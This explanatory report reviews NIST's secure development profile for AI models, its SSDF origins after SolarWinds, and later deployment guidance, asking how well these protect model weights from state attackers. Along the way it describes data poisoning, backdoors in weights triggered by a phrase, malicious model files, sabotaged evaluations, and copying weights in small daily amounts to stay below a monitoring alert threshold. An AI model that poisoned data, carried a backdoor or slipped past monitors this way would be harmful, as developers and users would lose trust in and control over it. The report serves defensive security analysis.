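# Secure development standards for AI models and their coverage of state-level attackers

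## How AI models are built and what a secure development standard covers

A secure development standard is a published set of practices for building software with fewer weaknesses and making it harder for outsiders to tamper with or steal. Software companies have followed such standards for about two decades. Since 2023 governments have extended them to AI models, which are unusually attractive to thieves. Making a large model takes months of computing and a great deal of money, and the result is one set of files containing the model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies those files can run the model. Criminals might want them, and so might foreign intelligence services, which have far more patience and money, so a measure that keeps out criminals may do little against an intelligence service.

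### From data to deployment

A company building a model for writing computer code first collects text from public web pages, code repositories and licensed collections. Engineers then filter out junk and duplicates. A thief at this stage could take the licensed data or the filtering recipe, which the company developed through many trials. Altering the data is easier, because anyone can put a page on the public web and wait for the company to copy it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material to make the resulting model misbehave in a chosen way. Here, that material might be a few thousand code samples that all contain the same subtle flaw. An attacker could also wipe the dataset, but the delay is usually not long if backups exist.

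Training comes next. The weights start as random numbers. A program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Machines fail along the way, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. A checkpoint from late in the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. An attacker might also change the training code or one of the many open-source libraries it relies on. Changing a library is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through something the target takes from others. An attacker who quietly corrupts the checkpoints before crashing the run could waste all the computing the company has paid for.

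The raw model predicts text but does not follow instructions well, so the company fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of good answers. This often involves a reward model, a second model that scores responses. An attacker who alters the reward model changes what the main model learns. Because the fine-tuning dataset is smaller, each example an attacker plants has more influence than it would in the first stage of training.

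After training, staff and outside testers evaluate the model by measuring what it can do and trying to make it do harm. The test records are themselves worth stealing because they list weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. A saboteur could falsify the results, or leak the test questions into the training data so that a dangerous model passes. Evaluation also creates more copies of the weights, because testers often run the model on different machines from those used to train it.

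At release, the company packages the final weights and sends them to the servers that will run them. An attacker could swap the package for an altered one on the way. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, attackers have no reason to steal them, and a swap becomes the main worry. In deployment, the weights and users' conversations are in the memory of many servers, perhaps in several countries and in data centres that other firms own. An attacker can target the weights or the conversations, change the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, or flood the service with requests until it stops working. A rival may not need to break in, because it can send the model millions of questions and train an imitation on the answers.

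A programmer can read ordinary source code and usually find the line that makes the program do what it does, but nobody can read a weight file that way. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI systems blur the usual boundary between code and data, and that some models may be too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Security therefore has to rely on provenance, the record of where a piece of software, data or a model came from and how it was made. For the code-writing model, a full record would name every dataset, the version of the training code, and the sequence of checkpoints that led to the final weights. Booth and colleagues concede that such a record is hard to keep. Engineers have established methods for tracking source code, but there are gaps in tracking the training and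 fine-tuning that produce the weights.

### Inside a training cluster

The company trains its model on a training cluster, which consists of thousands of linked machines in one or several buildings and sometimes contains more than a hundred thousand chips.

The chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processors, which do many multiplications at once. A model with a trillion weights, each taking two bytes, needs two terabytes of memory. That is far more than any one accelerator has, so engineers split such a model across many of them. During the run, the weights are spread across the cluster, and someone who controls a single server can read only the weights on it.

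Each accelerator does only part of the work, so the accelerators have to exchange results constantly. A dedicated fast network carries this traffic, and a slower, ordinary network handles logins and file transfers. An attacker with access to the fast network might read or change the results in transit. Even just slowing the network does damage, because the accelerators wait for one another and one bad link can hold up the rest.

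Storage holds the datasets and the checkpoints. With the most common training methods, a checkpoint contains the weights and two running averages for each weight, all at higher precision. The training program uses the averages to calculate the size of the next adjustment to each weight. A checkpoint of the trillion-weight model takes up about twelve terabytes, but a thief who only wants to run the model does not need most of this data. Checkpoint storage is a more convenient target than the accelerators because it keeps in one place the model that they hold in pieces, and because researchers need regular access to it.

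The last part is the management plane, the systems that start, configure, update and monitor the machines, separate from the work the machines do. It includes the scheduler that assigns jobs, the tools that install operating systems, and a small controller on each server that keeps working when the server is off. An administrator of these systems can reinstall a machine, load new firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) or shut down the whole cluster without opening any of the model's files. An attacker who stole one administrator account could do the same.

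### Practices, controls, certificates and laws

People use the word "standard" for several different things, and a company's claim to follow one implies more or less protection depending on which is meant. A practice is something an organisation does routinely, such as having a second engineer review each change to the code. A control is a specific safeguard that puts the practice into effect and that someone else can check, such as a code server that refuses any change without a second engineer's approval. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, publishes a large catalogue of controls alongside its guides to good practice.

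In certification, an outside auditor compares a company's practices with a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and issues a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the auditor found the required arrangements in place in the part of the company the audit covered, but it does not show that they would stop a capable attacker. An attestation is weaker evidence because it is the company's own signed statement about itself.

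Most security standards are not legally binding, but a buyer can write one into its contracts. If the buyer is large enough, the effect on sellers is close to that of a law. The US government took this approach with the Secure Software Development Framework.

### The Secure Software Development Framework

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is NIST's general set of practices for building software with fewer vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) collects these practices from existing industry and government documents and sorts them into four groups. The example of a firm that sells payroll software shows what each group involves.

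The first group, "prepare the organisation", covers the people, tools and working environments that have to be ready before anyone writes code. The payroll firm might put the server that assembles its finished program on a separate part of the network, give it almost no internet access, and require a second proof of identity at every login.

"Protect the software" means guarding it against tampering and unauthorised access. With each release, the firm could publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Customers recompute the fingerprint after downloading, and if the two differ, someone has changed the file.

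"Produce well-secured software" covers design, coding and testing. The payroll firm might run a fuzz tester, which feeds the program large amounts of malformed input, such as a salary file full of random characters, to find out what makes it crash.

The last group is "respond to vulnerabilities". For example, if a researcher reports that one screen of the program reveals other employees' pay, the firm fixes that screen, works out which coding mistake caused the leak, and searches the rest of the program for the same mistake.

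Souppaya and colleagues describe outcomes and leave the methods to the producer. The examples that accompany each task are optional, and the framework is explicitly not a checklist. They argue that this flexibility lets organisations of any size use the framework with any technology, and that producers have different risks. As a result, the framework sets no fixed level of security. It leaves each organisation to define terms such as "well-secured", and it does not specify what class of attacker the practices must withstand. Two firms could both truthfully say that they separate their build environment from everything else, even if one used a firewall rule and the other used a locked room with no outside connection, which an intelligence service would find much harder to get into.

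### SolarWinds and the federal mandate

The SSDF owes its official standing to an attack by such a service. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a network monitoring product called Orion, which many US federal agencies used. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's networks in a campaign that began in September 2019. The intruders first put harmless test code into Orion. From February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, a hidden way in, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent out with its regular updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The intruders then broke further into only a small number of valuable targets, including federal agencies, mainly to spy. The security firm FireEye detected an intrusion in its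 own systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion.

*SUNSPOT*, a report by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes malware found on a SolarWinds build server, a machine that turns source code into a finished program. The malware waited until the server began to compile Orion, then replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. It also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, since a failed build might have alerted a developer. Reviewers would have found nothing wrong with the code in the repository. A published fingerprint would not have helped either, because SolarWinds would have computed it from the program that already contained the backdoor.

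President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), lists SolarWinds first among the incidents behind the order, followed by the attacks on Microsoft Exchange and the Colonial Pipeline. It presents federal purchasing power as the way to change the market. The order itself, the White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), directed NIST to issue guidance on securing the software supply chain. The order's list of items for that guidance starts with administratively separate build environments and later includes records of code provenance and attestations by producers that they follow secure practices.

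NIST published the first SSDF in April 2020, months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds compromise, so the attack did not give rise to the framework. It did shape the framework's revision and how the government used it. In the September 2021 draft, NIST added a practice on secure development environments, and Souppaya and colleagues match the order's demand for separate build environments to a task within that practice. Version 1.1 makes other suggestions that address the same weakness, including reproducible builds. If two independent machines compile the same source and get different results, something has interfered with one of them. This check would be a strong defence against the SolarWinds method, provided the attacker has not reached both machines. It works poorly for AI, where training takes the place of compiling. No company will readily repeat a training run of several months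 to compare the results, and tiny differences in the order of calculations could make the results differ anyway.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, made compliance compulsory by requiring agencies to obtain a signed self-attestation before using certain software. OMB dropped the requirement on 23 January 2026, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reports. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Vought gives no figures for the burden, but the point about hardware is fair and applies with some force to training clusters. Each agency now decides for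 itself whether to ask for the attestation form or refer to the SSDF.

### The order that commissioned an AI version

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, extended the approach to AI. It instructed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security. NIST held a workshop in January 2024 and published the companion that July as SP 800-218A (the Profile). The Profile covers the stages from sourcing data to integrating a model into other software, but not deployment or operation.

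President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that month, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed the Profile as final in May 2026. The Profile no longer had a presidential order behind it, but its legal position had hardly changed, since companies had always been free to ignore it.

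The general framework is being revised in response to another executive order. The December 2025 draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), proposes two new practices, one on improving the development process over time and one on delivering updates reliably. The Profile supplements version 1.1.

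## The NIST secure development profile for AI models

Most of the Profile is a long table that lists the SSDF's tasks and, beside each one, advice for organisations that build AI models. The Profile omits the SSDF's examples of how to carry out the tasks, so a company needs both documents.

A task number such as PS.1.3 gives the group, the practice within that group and the task within that practice. PO stands for "prepare the organisation", PS for "protect the software", PW for "produce well-secured software" and RV for "respond to vulnerabilities". The Profile has 48 tasks, six of which are not in SSDF 1.1. Four of the six concern training data, one concerns model weights and one concerns monitoring development environments. For ten of the older tasks, the Profile adds nothing about AI. One of the ten is PO.5.2, on securing developers' computers. This omission is a little surprising, since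 a login stolen from a researcher's laptop could be an easy way into a training cluster.

Each task has a suggested priority. High means the task is critically important for the security of model development compared with other tasks. Medium means it directly supports that security, and low means it helps but is generally no more important than most other tasks. Twenty-one tasks are high, 22 are medium and five are low, so a company with limited money still has to decide which of many high-priority tasks to do first. Booth and colleagues intend the priorities only as a starting point for the company's own ranking.

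Each piece of advice within a task also has a label: R for a recommendation (something the organisation should do), C for a consideration (something it should consider doing), or N for a note (which only gives information). PS.1.1.C1, the first consideration under PS.1.1, reads "Consider preventing all human access to model weights." A company that considers this and decides against it has still followed the Profile. The label is independent of the priority, so a high-priority task such as PS.1.1 can contain advice that a company is free to decline. Even the recommendations are flexible, because Booth and colleagues expect organisations to "adapt, customize, and omit items as necessary".

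### Preparing people and machines

Under the first group of practices, a company writes down its security requirements, including those for training models, and passes the relevant ones on to its software suppliers. It assigns responsibilities to data scientists as well as programmers, and teaches them about the threats to models. It should also choose model architectures and training techniques with cybersecurity, privacy and reproducibility in mind, which brings security into decisions that researchers normally base on performance alone.

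Booth and colleagues write in a note that automated tools will ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing model development. This makes sense because no team can read billions of documents or watch thousands of machines by hand. But a company that relies on automation has to trust its tools a great deal. The SolarWinds intruders worked inside an automated build system, and an attacker who controls the program that checks the datasets can make it approve anything. Under PO.3.2, a company should verify the security of its tools "at a frequency commensurate with risk", which could mean every night or once a year.

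PO.5.1, a high-priority task, is to separate and protect each environment involved in development. For a company that trains a large model, these might be the machines for small experiments, the main training cluster, the test machines and the servers that prepare releases. Booth and colleagues make six recommendations for this task. For example, the company should give its training pipelines (the chains of programs that turn data into a model) and its model registry (the catalogue of model versions) no more access than they need. It should continuously monitor training activity and changes to models in the registry. It should also search constantly for passwords and keys left in readable form, a common mistake that greatly helps intruders.

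The advice on separation itself is weaker, because the profile lists separating the environments in which programs run only as a consideration, "to the extent feasible". The task's wording does call for separation, so a company can't ignore it altogether, but the text sets no minimum. Two clusters might count as separate even if they share administrator accounts.

PO.5.3 is the first of the new tasks and has high priority. It calls for continuous monitoring of how software performs and behaves in development environments to spot suspicious activity. The monitoring should cover every component that hosts a model or related resources, such as weights, training datasets and the interfaces through which other programs use the model. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model "passes a risk threshold".

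The company has to choose that threshold. Suppose it sets an alert for any account that copies more than 100 gigabytes in a day. An intruder who tries to take two terabytes of weights in one night will set it off, but one who takes ten gigabytes a day will have all of them in 200 days without triggering an alert. A lower threshold would catch the slower theft, but it would also flag researchers doing ordinary work, and staff who see fifty false alarms a day soon stop reading them. A company that worries mainly about criminals might reasonably accept the higher threshold. If it worries about an intelligence service, it would need to track what each account copies over months, though PO.5.3 contains no instruction to do so.

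### Protecting weights and data

In SSDF 1.1 the practice PS.1 is about protecting code. Booth and colleagues rewrote it to cover data as well.

PS.1.1 calls for least privilege, meaning that people and programs get only the access their work requires. The Profile extends this from code to models, weights, pipelines and reward models. The company should store reward models separately from the main models and the data, presumably so that an intruder who reaches the main models or the data cannot also change the scoring that guides training.

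It should also permit only indirect access to the weights. Booth and colleagues don't define indirect access, but it presumably means that a researcher may start a training job, or send the model questions and read its answers, through a program that doesn't expose the weight files. The profile lists a stricter measure, preventing all human access, only as a consideration. That presumably means only automated processes could handle the weights, and nobody could reach them even through an intermediary.

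The gap between the two matters if the attacker is a state. An intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee, or take over the employee's account, and then use whatever access that person has. Indirect access limits the damage as long as the program between the user and the weights has no flaw that lets the user reach the weight files. A rule against all human access would leave fewer people worth bribing, but it would make debugging much slower, because researchers sometimes need to look at the weights to find out why a run has gone wrong. So there is a case for making the rule optional, but a company can then follow the high-priority task in full and still leave many employees with some route to the weights.

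PS.1.2, another new high-priority task, is to protect all training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and changes. (Aligning data are examples that teach a model to behave as its developers intend.) The company should continuously monitor the integrity of all these data, and the confidentiality of any that aren't public. One way to check integrity is to record a cryptographic hash of each file on arrival and check the file against it before training. This detects changes made while the file was in the company's storage, but not poisoning that happened before it arrived, because the hash was then taken from the poisoned file.

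PS.1.3, also new and high priority, does the same for the weights and configuration parameters. The company should keep these separate from the training data, restrict access to them, and monitor their integrity. For closed models, whose weights the company does not publish, it should also monitor their confidentiality.

The last recommendation under PS.1.3 is the closest the Profile comes to strong protection. The company should choose additional "risk-proportionate" measures to protect the weights. Booth and colleagues give five examples: encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation (two or more people must approve an action) and air-gapped environments (which have no outside network connection).

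A hash shows that someone has altered a file but doesn't stop anyone from copying it, whereas an air gap would force most thieves to get a person or a device into the building. A company that computes a hash for its weight file and one that keeps its weights in a sealed facility could both claim to follow this recommendation. The recommendation is vague for a reason, since an air gap would be pointless for a model that anyone can download and ruinous for a start-up that fine-tunes small models. But the Profile doesn't match measures to levels of risk. Its only outside reference for PS.1.3 is the entry on model theft in a list of common weaknesses in language-model applications by OWASP, a security nonprofit.

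The rest of the group is about releases. A company should give its customers hashes or digital signatures for the model and its parts, and sign any later changes (PS.2.1, medium). It should archive what went into each release, with documentation of the entire training process (PS.3.1, low), and record the provenance of the model, including the libraries and frameworks used to build it (PS.3.2, medium). The profile lists disclosing the provenance of the training data only as a consideration, which makes the work harder for anyone who later builds on the model.

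### Checking the data

The third group contains a whole practice, PW.3, that is not in SSDF 1.1. It is meant to keep data that would harm a model's security out of training and testing.

The profile's high-priority task, PW.3.1, is to analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use. Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and ask companies to consider having a person examine the data too. Poisoned data could get past all of these. Suppose three thousand of the hundred million samples for a code-writing model contain the same subtle flaw. Anomaly detection looks for unusual records, and these look like ordinary code. A filter finds them only if someone already knows what the flaw looks like. A person who reads a thousand samples at random has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of them. The checks would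 still catch clumsier attacks and plain errors, which are probably far more common, but passing them is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

PW.3.2, which has medium priority, offers some help when the checks fail. The company tracks the provenance of its data where known and lists the data whose provenance is unknown. That list may be more useful than the provenance records, because an investigator can start with the data on it. Booth and colleagues concede that verification isn't always possible. For text from the public web, even a complete record may contain only an address and a date, not who wrote the page or why.

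The last new task, PW.3.3, is to include adversarial samples in the training and testing data. These are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a request for malware disguised as a school exercise. The model trains on such requests together with the right responses, and testers check whether it resists others of the same kind. The company should have a process for testing the samples and limits on their use. The task helps protect the finished model against users who try to trick it, but it doesn't protect against theft.

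### Checking models that came from elsewhere

Few companies build everything themselves, and Booth and colleagues ask them to consider using an existing model instead of creating a new one. PW.4.4, a high-priority task, covers the components they acquire. Before using an acquired model, a company should verify its integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The same checks apply to acquired datasets, reward models, configuration parameters and adaptation layers, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves.

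PW.7.2, also high priority, adds that a company should scan all its AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. Some popular model file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and scanners can recognise much of this code. A backdoor can also be in the weights themselves, making the model behave normally until its input contains a certain phrase. A scanner that looks for malicious code can't detect this kind of backdoor, since the weights are only numbers, and testers would find it only if they happened to try the phrase or something close to it.

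A simple remedy for malicious code in model files is to use a format that can store only numbers. Booth and colleagues mention this under PW.6.1, which says companies should consider "secure model serialization mechanisms". (Serialisation means writing a model to a file so that another program can load it.) But PW.6.1 is a low-priority task, and the advice is only a consideration, whereas scanning is a recommendation under a high-priority task. For this problem the order looks backwards, because an attacker with time can try code against the well-known scanners until something passes, while a safe format would permanently block this kind of attack. The likely explanation is that PW.6.1 was always about compilers and build tools, where a low priority made sense, and the advice on model files inherited that priority.

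Some of the wording in this group is stricter than in the general framework. Under PW.2.1, SSDF 1.1 calls for a design review by a qualified person from outside the project, automated processes, or both. The Profile changes "and/or" to "and", so a company needs both. Under PW.8.2, the Profile also firmly recommends retesting models after retraining or adding new data sources. This is sensible because a small amount of new data can change how a model behaves on seemingly unrelated matters.

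### Responding when a model is bad

When a payroll firm finds a bug, it corrects the faulty lines of code and sends out an update. A company that discovers poisoned training data can't fix its model this way, because the bad behaviour doesn't come from faulty lines of code. Further training might suppress the behaviour, but it would be hard to confirm that it was gone, and the alternative could be repeating months of work.

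Under RV.2.2, which has high priority, plans for dealing with a vulnerability should take into account the time and expense of rebuilding the model. The company should set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. It should also consider being ready to stop using the model at any moment and carry on by other means. For example, a bank that uses a model to screen payments would want enough trained staff, or an older program, to take over the same day.

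A company can go back to an earlier version only if it has kept one and knows that it is clean. PS.3.1, on archiving releases, is one of the five low-priority tasks. The company also needs the old training data to find out when the poisoning happened, but keeping those data is only a consideration under PS.1.2. A company that used the priorities to set its budget could therefore have a plan for withdrawing a poisoned model but no clean version to replace it with.

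### A fine-tuned model on a rented cluster

To see how the tasks fit together, suppose a ten-person company wants a model that drafts replies to tenants' repair requests. It downloads an open model, rents a cluster for a week, and fine-tunes the model on 40,000 past letters from three housing associations, plus a public collection of customer-service conversations. It then publishes the new weights so that any landlord can run the model.

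Booth and colleagues give attestations of the integrity and provenance of training datasets as an example of evidence. A careful team could also keep the other records below.

| Step | Main tasks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Download the open model | PW.4.4, PW.6.1, PW.7.2 | The publisher's hash or signature and the result of the comparison; scan and test results; a record of the file format |
| Collect the letters and conversations | PS.1.2, PW.3.1, PW.3.2, PW.3.3 | A list of sources with unknown origins marked; a log of deleted records and the reasons; a hash of the final dataset; the adversarial samples and how the team tested them |
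| Set up the rented cluster | PO.2.1, PO.5.1 | A contract that assigns security duties; a list of accounts and permissions; network settings |
| Fine-tune | PO.5.3, PS.1.1, PS.1.3 | Access logs; alerts and what staff did about them; a hash of each checkpoint |
| Test | PW.8.1, PW.8.2 | A test plan, the results, and a list of problems with their fixes |
| Publish | PS.2.1, PS.3.1, PS.3.2 | A signature for the weights; an archive of code, data and settings; a provenance record |
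| Maintain | RV.1.1, RV.1.3, RV.2.2 | A contact for reports; a disclosure policy; written criteria for withdrawing the model |

This is a lot of work for ten people, though software can produce most of the logs and hashes. If something went wrong, the records would help the team work out which files had changed and who had touched them, but they are less useful for confirming that nothing is wrong.

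When a team downloads a model, a matching hash confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the model was free of tampering before then. The team should also verify the model's provenance, for which it depends on the publisher. Since the publisher need only consider disclosing where its training data came from, the team may well have to record the data's origin as unknown.

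At the cluster, the team's logs cover only the accounts and machines it controls. The firm that owns the hardware runs the management plane, and its administrators can use it to reach the machines without appearing in the team's logs. The Profile addresses producers of models, producers of systems that use models, and organisations that acquire those systems. A firm that only rents out the machines is none of these, although a note under PO.2.1 suggests writing the responsibilities of third-party providers into agreements. NIST has since drafted a separate document on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, its list of threats includes insiders and tampering with firmware.

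Under PS.3.2, the team should track models it has trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict them to people who already have access to those data. Tenants' letters contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and a model can repeat fragments of its training data. If the team can't reliably remove these details, it should perhaps not publish the weights.

Once the team has published its model, it has to worry about tampering rather than theft. A signature protects only those landlords who use it to check that their copy is genuine. If the team later finds a backdoor, it can replace the model on its own site and warn people, but it cannot delete copies that others have downloaded. The criteria for withdrawal under RV.2.2 are therefore much more useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

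### The limits that the text sets itself

Organisations outside government may use the Profile voluntarily. Booth and colleagues call it a "starting point" for a risk-based approach and "not a checklist to follow", and they tell organisations to weigh cost and feasibility as well as risk when choosing among the tasks. They advise companies that can't fully secure some part of a model's history to do what they can and document what remains uncovered. This advice deserves more attention than it is likely to get, since a customer would learn more from a frank list of gaps than from a page of assurances.

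The Profile also has no implementation examples. NIST was considering adding a column of them in a future version, each a single sentence suggesting a way to carry out part of a task. Until then, a company has to rely on the examples in SSDF 1.1, which were written for ordinary software. An example about protecting a code repository is only of limited help in protecting a twelve-terabyte checkpoint.

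The exclusion of deployment and operation is in line with SSDF 1.1 and the executive order that commissioned the Profile. The exclusion is not quite complete, because RV.1.1 recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, much of which has to happen after release. But the servers that run a model for users hold complete copies of its weights, often for years, and a company could follow every task in the Profile without securing those servers.

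The Profile's scope is also narrow because it covers only cybersecurity. A company could use it to make sure that nobody tampers with a model and that the published copy is genuine, but the Profile would not help the company decide whether the model is too dangerous to publish. NIST covers other kinds of risk in separate documents.

The profile also does not name any class of attacker. The practice on development environments refers to "internal and external threats". Under PW.1.1, companies should study the threats to their models, and the examples include poisoning of training data, supply-chain attacks, and the theft of weights. These are kinds of attack, and they do not distinguish between a student, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service, each of which might try to steal weights.

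One can defend the omission, since a company that does the threat study properly will ask who might attack it, and a developer of medical transcription software has different enemies from a developer of the most capable models. A fixed list of attackers might also go out of date quickly. But so many recommendations depend on the word "risk" that a company's guess about its attackers determines almost everything else. The company is badly placed to guess, because foreign intelligence services do not announce their interest and the evidence of it is often secret. It also has a financial reason to underestimate the threat. RAND, a research institute, had taken the opposite approach in May 2024, two months before the final Profile, with a scale that lists the attackers first and bases the defences on them.

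The profile's tasks, priorities and recommendations are the same for a dual-use foundation model as for a harmless image generator, even though its title mentions dual-use foundation models. Any difference in treatment has to come from the company's own view of its risks. The glossary uses the executive order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires at least tens of billions of parameters and includes, as one example of a serious risk, helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

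### The draft and the comments on it

Booth and colleagues published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The final version came out on 26 July.

In its response, OpenPolicy (2024), a company that connects technology firms with policymakers, argued that traditional methods of detecting attacks are too slow and too manual for AI, and that NIST should promote automated tools that detect threats in real time. It also wanted NIST to look beyond the development life cycle to the risks that a model introduces into other software, and it proposed a common testing method that would treat cybersecurity separately from harms such as bias. OpenPolicy works with several firms that sell AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in these recommendations, though its point about scale is similar to the one Booth and colleagues make about automation. In its general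 remarks, it warned of "malicious actors" whose techniques are becoming more sophisticated, but did not distinguish criminals from foreign states.

The letter quotes each of the draft's tasks, so the draft can be compared with the final version. In the draft, PO.5.1 had one recommendation, to monitor and limit how much users could use a model. The final version has six, and the additions include least privilege for training pipelines, continuous monitoring of training activity, and searches for readable passwords. Separation of environments is a consideration in both versions. The draft's examples were sandboxes and containers, which isolate programs that may share a machine, while the final version uses broader terms such as segmentation.

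Continuous monitoring was OpenPolicy's main theme, so its letter may have had some influence here, but other respondents could have asked for the same. NIST did not accept all of the letter's wording. OpenPolicy wanted companies to "continuously update" their security requirements under PO.1.1, but the final text still has companies "maintain" them over time.

### The Profile's standing in 2026

The Profile supplements SSDF 1.1, so its future depends partly on version 1.2. In Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, President Trump called for an update with practices and examples for secure and reliable software development and delivery. Booth and colleagues published a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST planned to publish the final text by 31 March 2026. It seems to have missed that date, since version 1.1 was still the latest final version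 when NIST last updated its project page on 13 April.

The Profile has no counterpart to either of the draft's two new practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on reliable updates. Under PS.4, customers should preferably be able to control the updates they receive. But AI companies can replace the model behind an online service overnight, and a customer's software may then behave differently from how it did in testing. Advice on how PS.4 applies to hosted models would be useful, but none exists yet.

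NIST also proposed new or reworded examples for several existing tasks, including PW.4.4 on acquired components and RV.2.2 on responding to vulnerabilities. The Profile has no examples of its own, so these changes would affect its readers too. The NIST project page lists plans for practical demonstrations and a version of the framework for open-source software, but not for a revision of the Profile.

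It is hard to tell how many companies use the Profile. They don't have to report using it, no auditor certifies them against it, and federal agencies no longer have to collect attestations for the general framework. NIST invited other organisations to write their own adaptations of the SSDF, but in April 2026 it knew of none. The clearest sign of official interest is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. It lists "secure development practices for foundation models" among the preparations for an incident, a phrase that closely resembles the Profile's title.

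## Government guidance on deploying and operating AI systems

The Profile's guidance ends when a company puts its model on servers for other people to use. After that, the company has to turn to other documents, some older than the Profile.

The earliest guidance is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. Several AI companies contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as did RAND. The guidelines apply to all types of AI system, "not just frontier models" (CISA, 2023), which helps to explain why much of the advice is general.

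In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and for protecting the government's most sensitive systems, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance expands on the parts about deployment and operation, and is for organisations that run a model someone else developed. In its press release, NSA (2024) named the owners of national security systems and defence contractors as the intended readers. The Profile no longer covers a company that serves its own model to the public, and the NSA's guidance was not written for one, though most of its advice would still make sense there.

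The European standard EN 304 223 closes this gap. It began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that built on the 2023 guidelines. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which adopted it nearly unchanged as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December of that year. Both texts have 13 principles and assign duties to "developers", who create or adapt models, and "system operators", who run them. A company that builds and serves its own model has both sets of duties.

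### The four stages of the 2023 guidelines

A bank might license a model from an AI company and run it on the bank's own servers as a customer assistant. The weights are secret, and the AI company would lose a great deal if they leaked.

At the design stage, a bank building an AI assistant decides whether it needs AI at all and studies what could go wrong. The UK NCSC and CISA advise the bank to treat a model file from another company as untrusted code, by scanning it and opening it in an isolated environment. If the assistant can take actions, such as blocking a stolen card, the bank should restrict which ones.

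At the development stage, the bank should track its models, data, prompts and logs, know where they all are, and be able to restore a known good state after an attack. It should also record its technical debt, the shortcuts engineers take to finish sooner. The UK NCSC and CISA expect AI projects to have a lot of it because AI development moves fast and lacks well-established protocols.

Deployment covers protecting the servers and the model, planning for incidents, and testing security before release. During operation and maintenance, the bank watches for sudden and gradual changes in the assistant's behaviour, logs what customers type as far as privacy law allows, manages updates, and shares what it learns with other organisations.

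The UK NCSC and CISA guidance describes what a well-run organisation does ("You apply appropriate access controls"), without separating requirements from recommendations. The British code and the ETSI standard use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company can tell which parts it must follow to claim that it meets the standard.

### Weights on a live server

The UK NCSC and CISA recommend controls on the query interface to protect against rivals who imitate a model by querying it. To protect the weights from direct theft, they recommend "standard cyber security best practices", which is very general advice. They also recommend that developers publish hashes or signatures of the model files as soon as training ends, but this protects only against tampering.

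The NSA's guidance is much more specific. It recommends encrypting the weights in storage and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that decrypts data on demand. In the example of the bank, the weights would be stored encrypted on a disk. When a server started, it would prove its identity to the module, get the weights decrypted, and load them into its accelerators' memory. A thief who took the disk or a backup would be unable to use the weights.

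Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model is running, because ordinary accelerators need unencrypted weights for their calculations. Someone who controls the server's operating system may then be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing, a feature of some newer chips, shields memory from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The NSA does not mention confidential computing, but it recommends hardware protection for stored weights "as feasible".

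The NSA advises companies to "aggressively isolate" stored model weights, for example in a separate enclave with very restricted access. It also suggests disabling unneeded hardware connections and protecting the machine against emanations and side channels. Equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws varying amounts of power as it runs, and a skilled attacker with the right instruments can sometimes infer secrets from these. Few criminals would go to this trouble when stealing a password is much easier, so the NSA probably had more capable attackers in mind.

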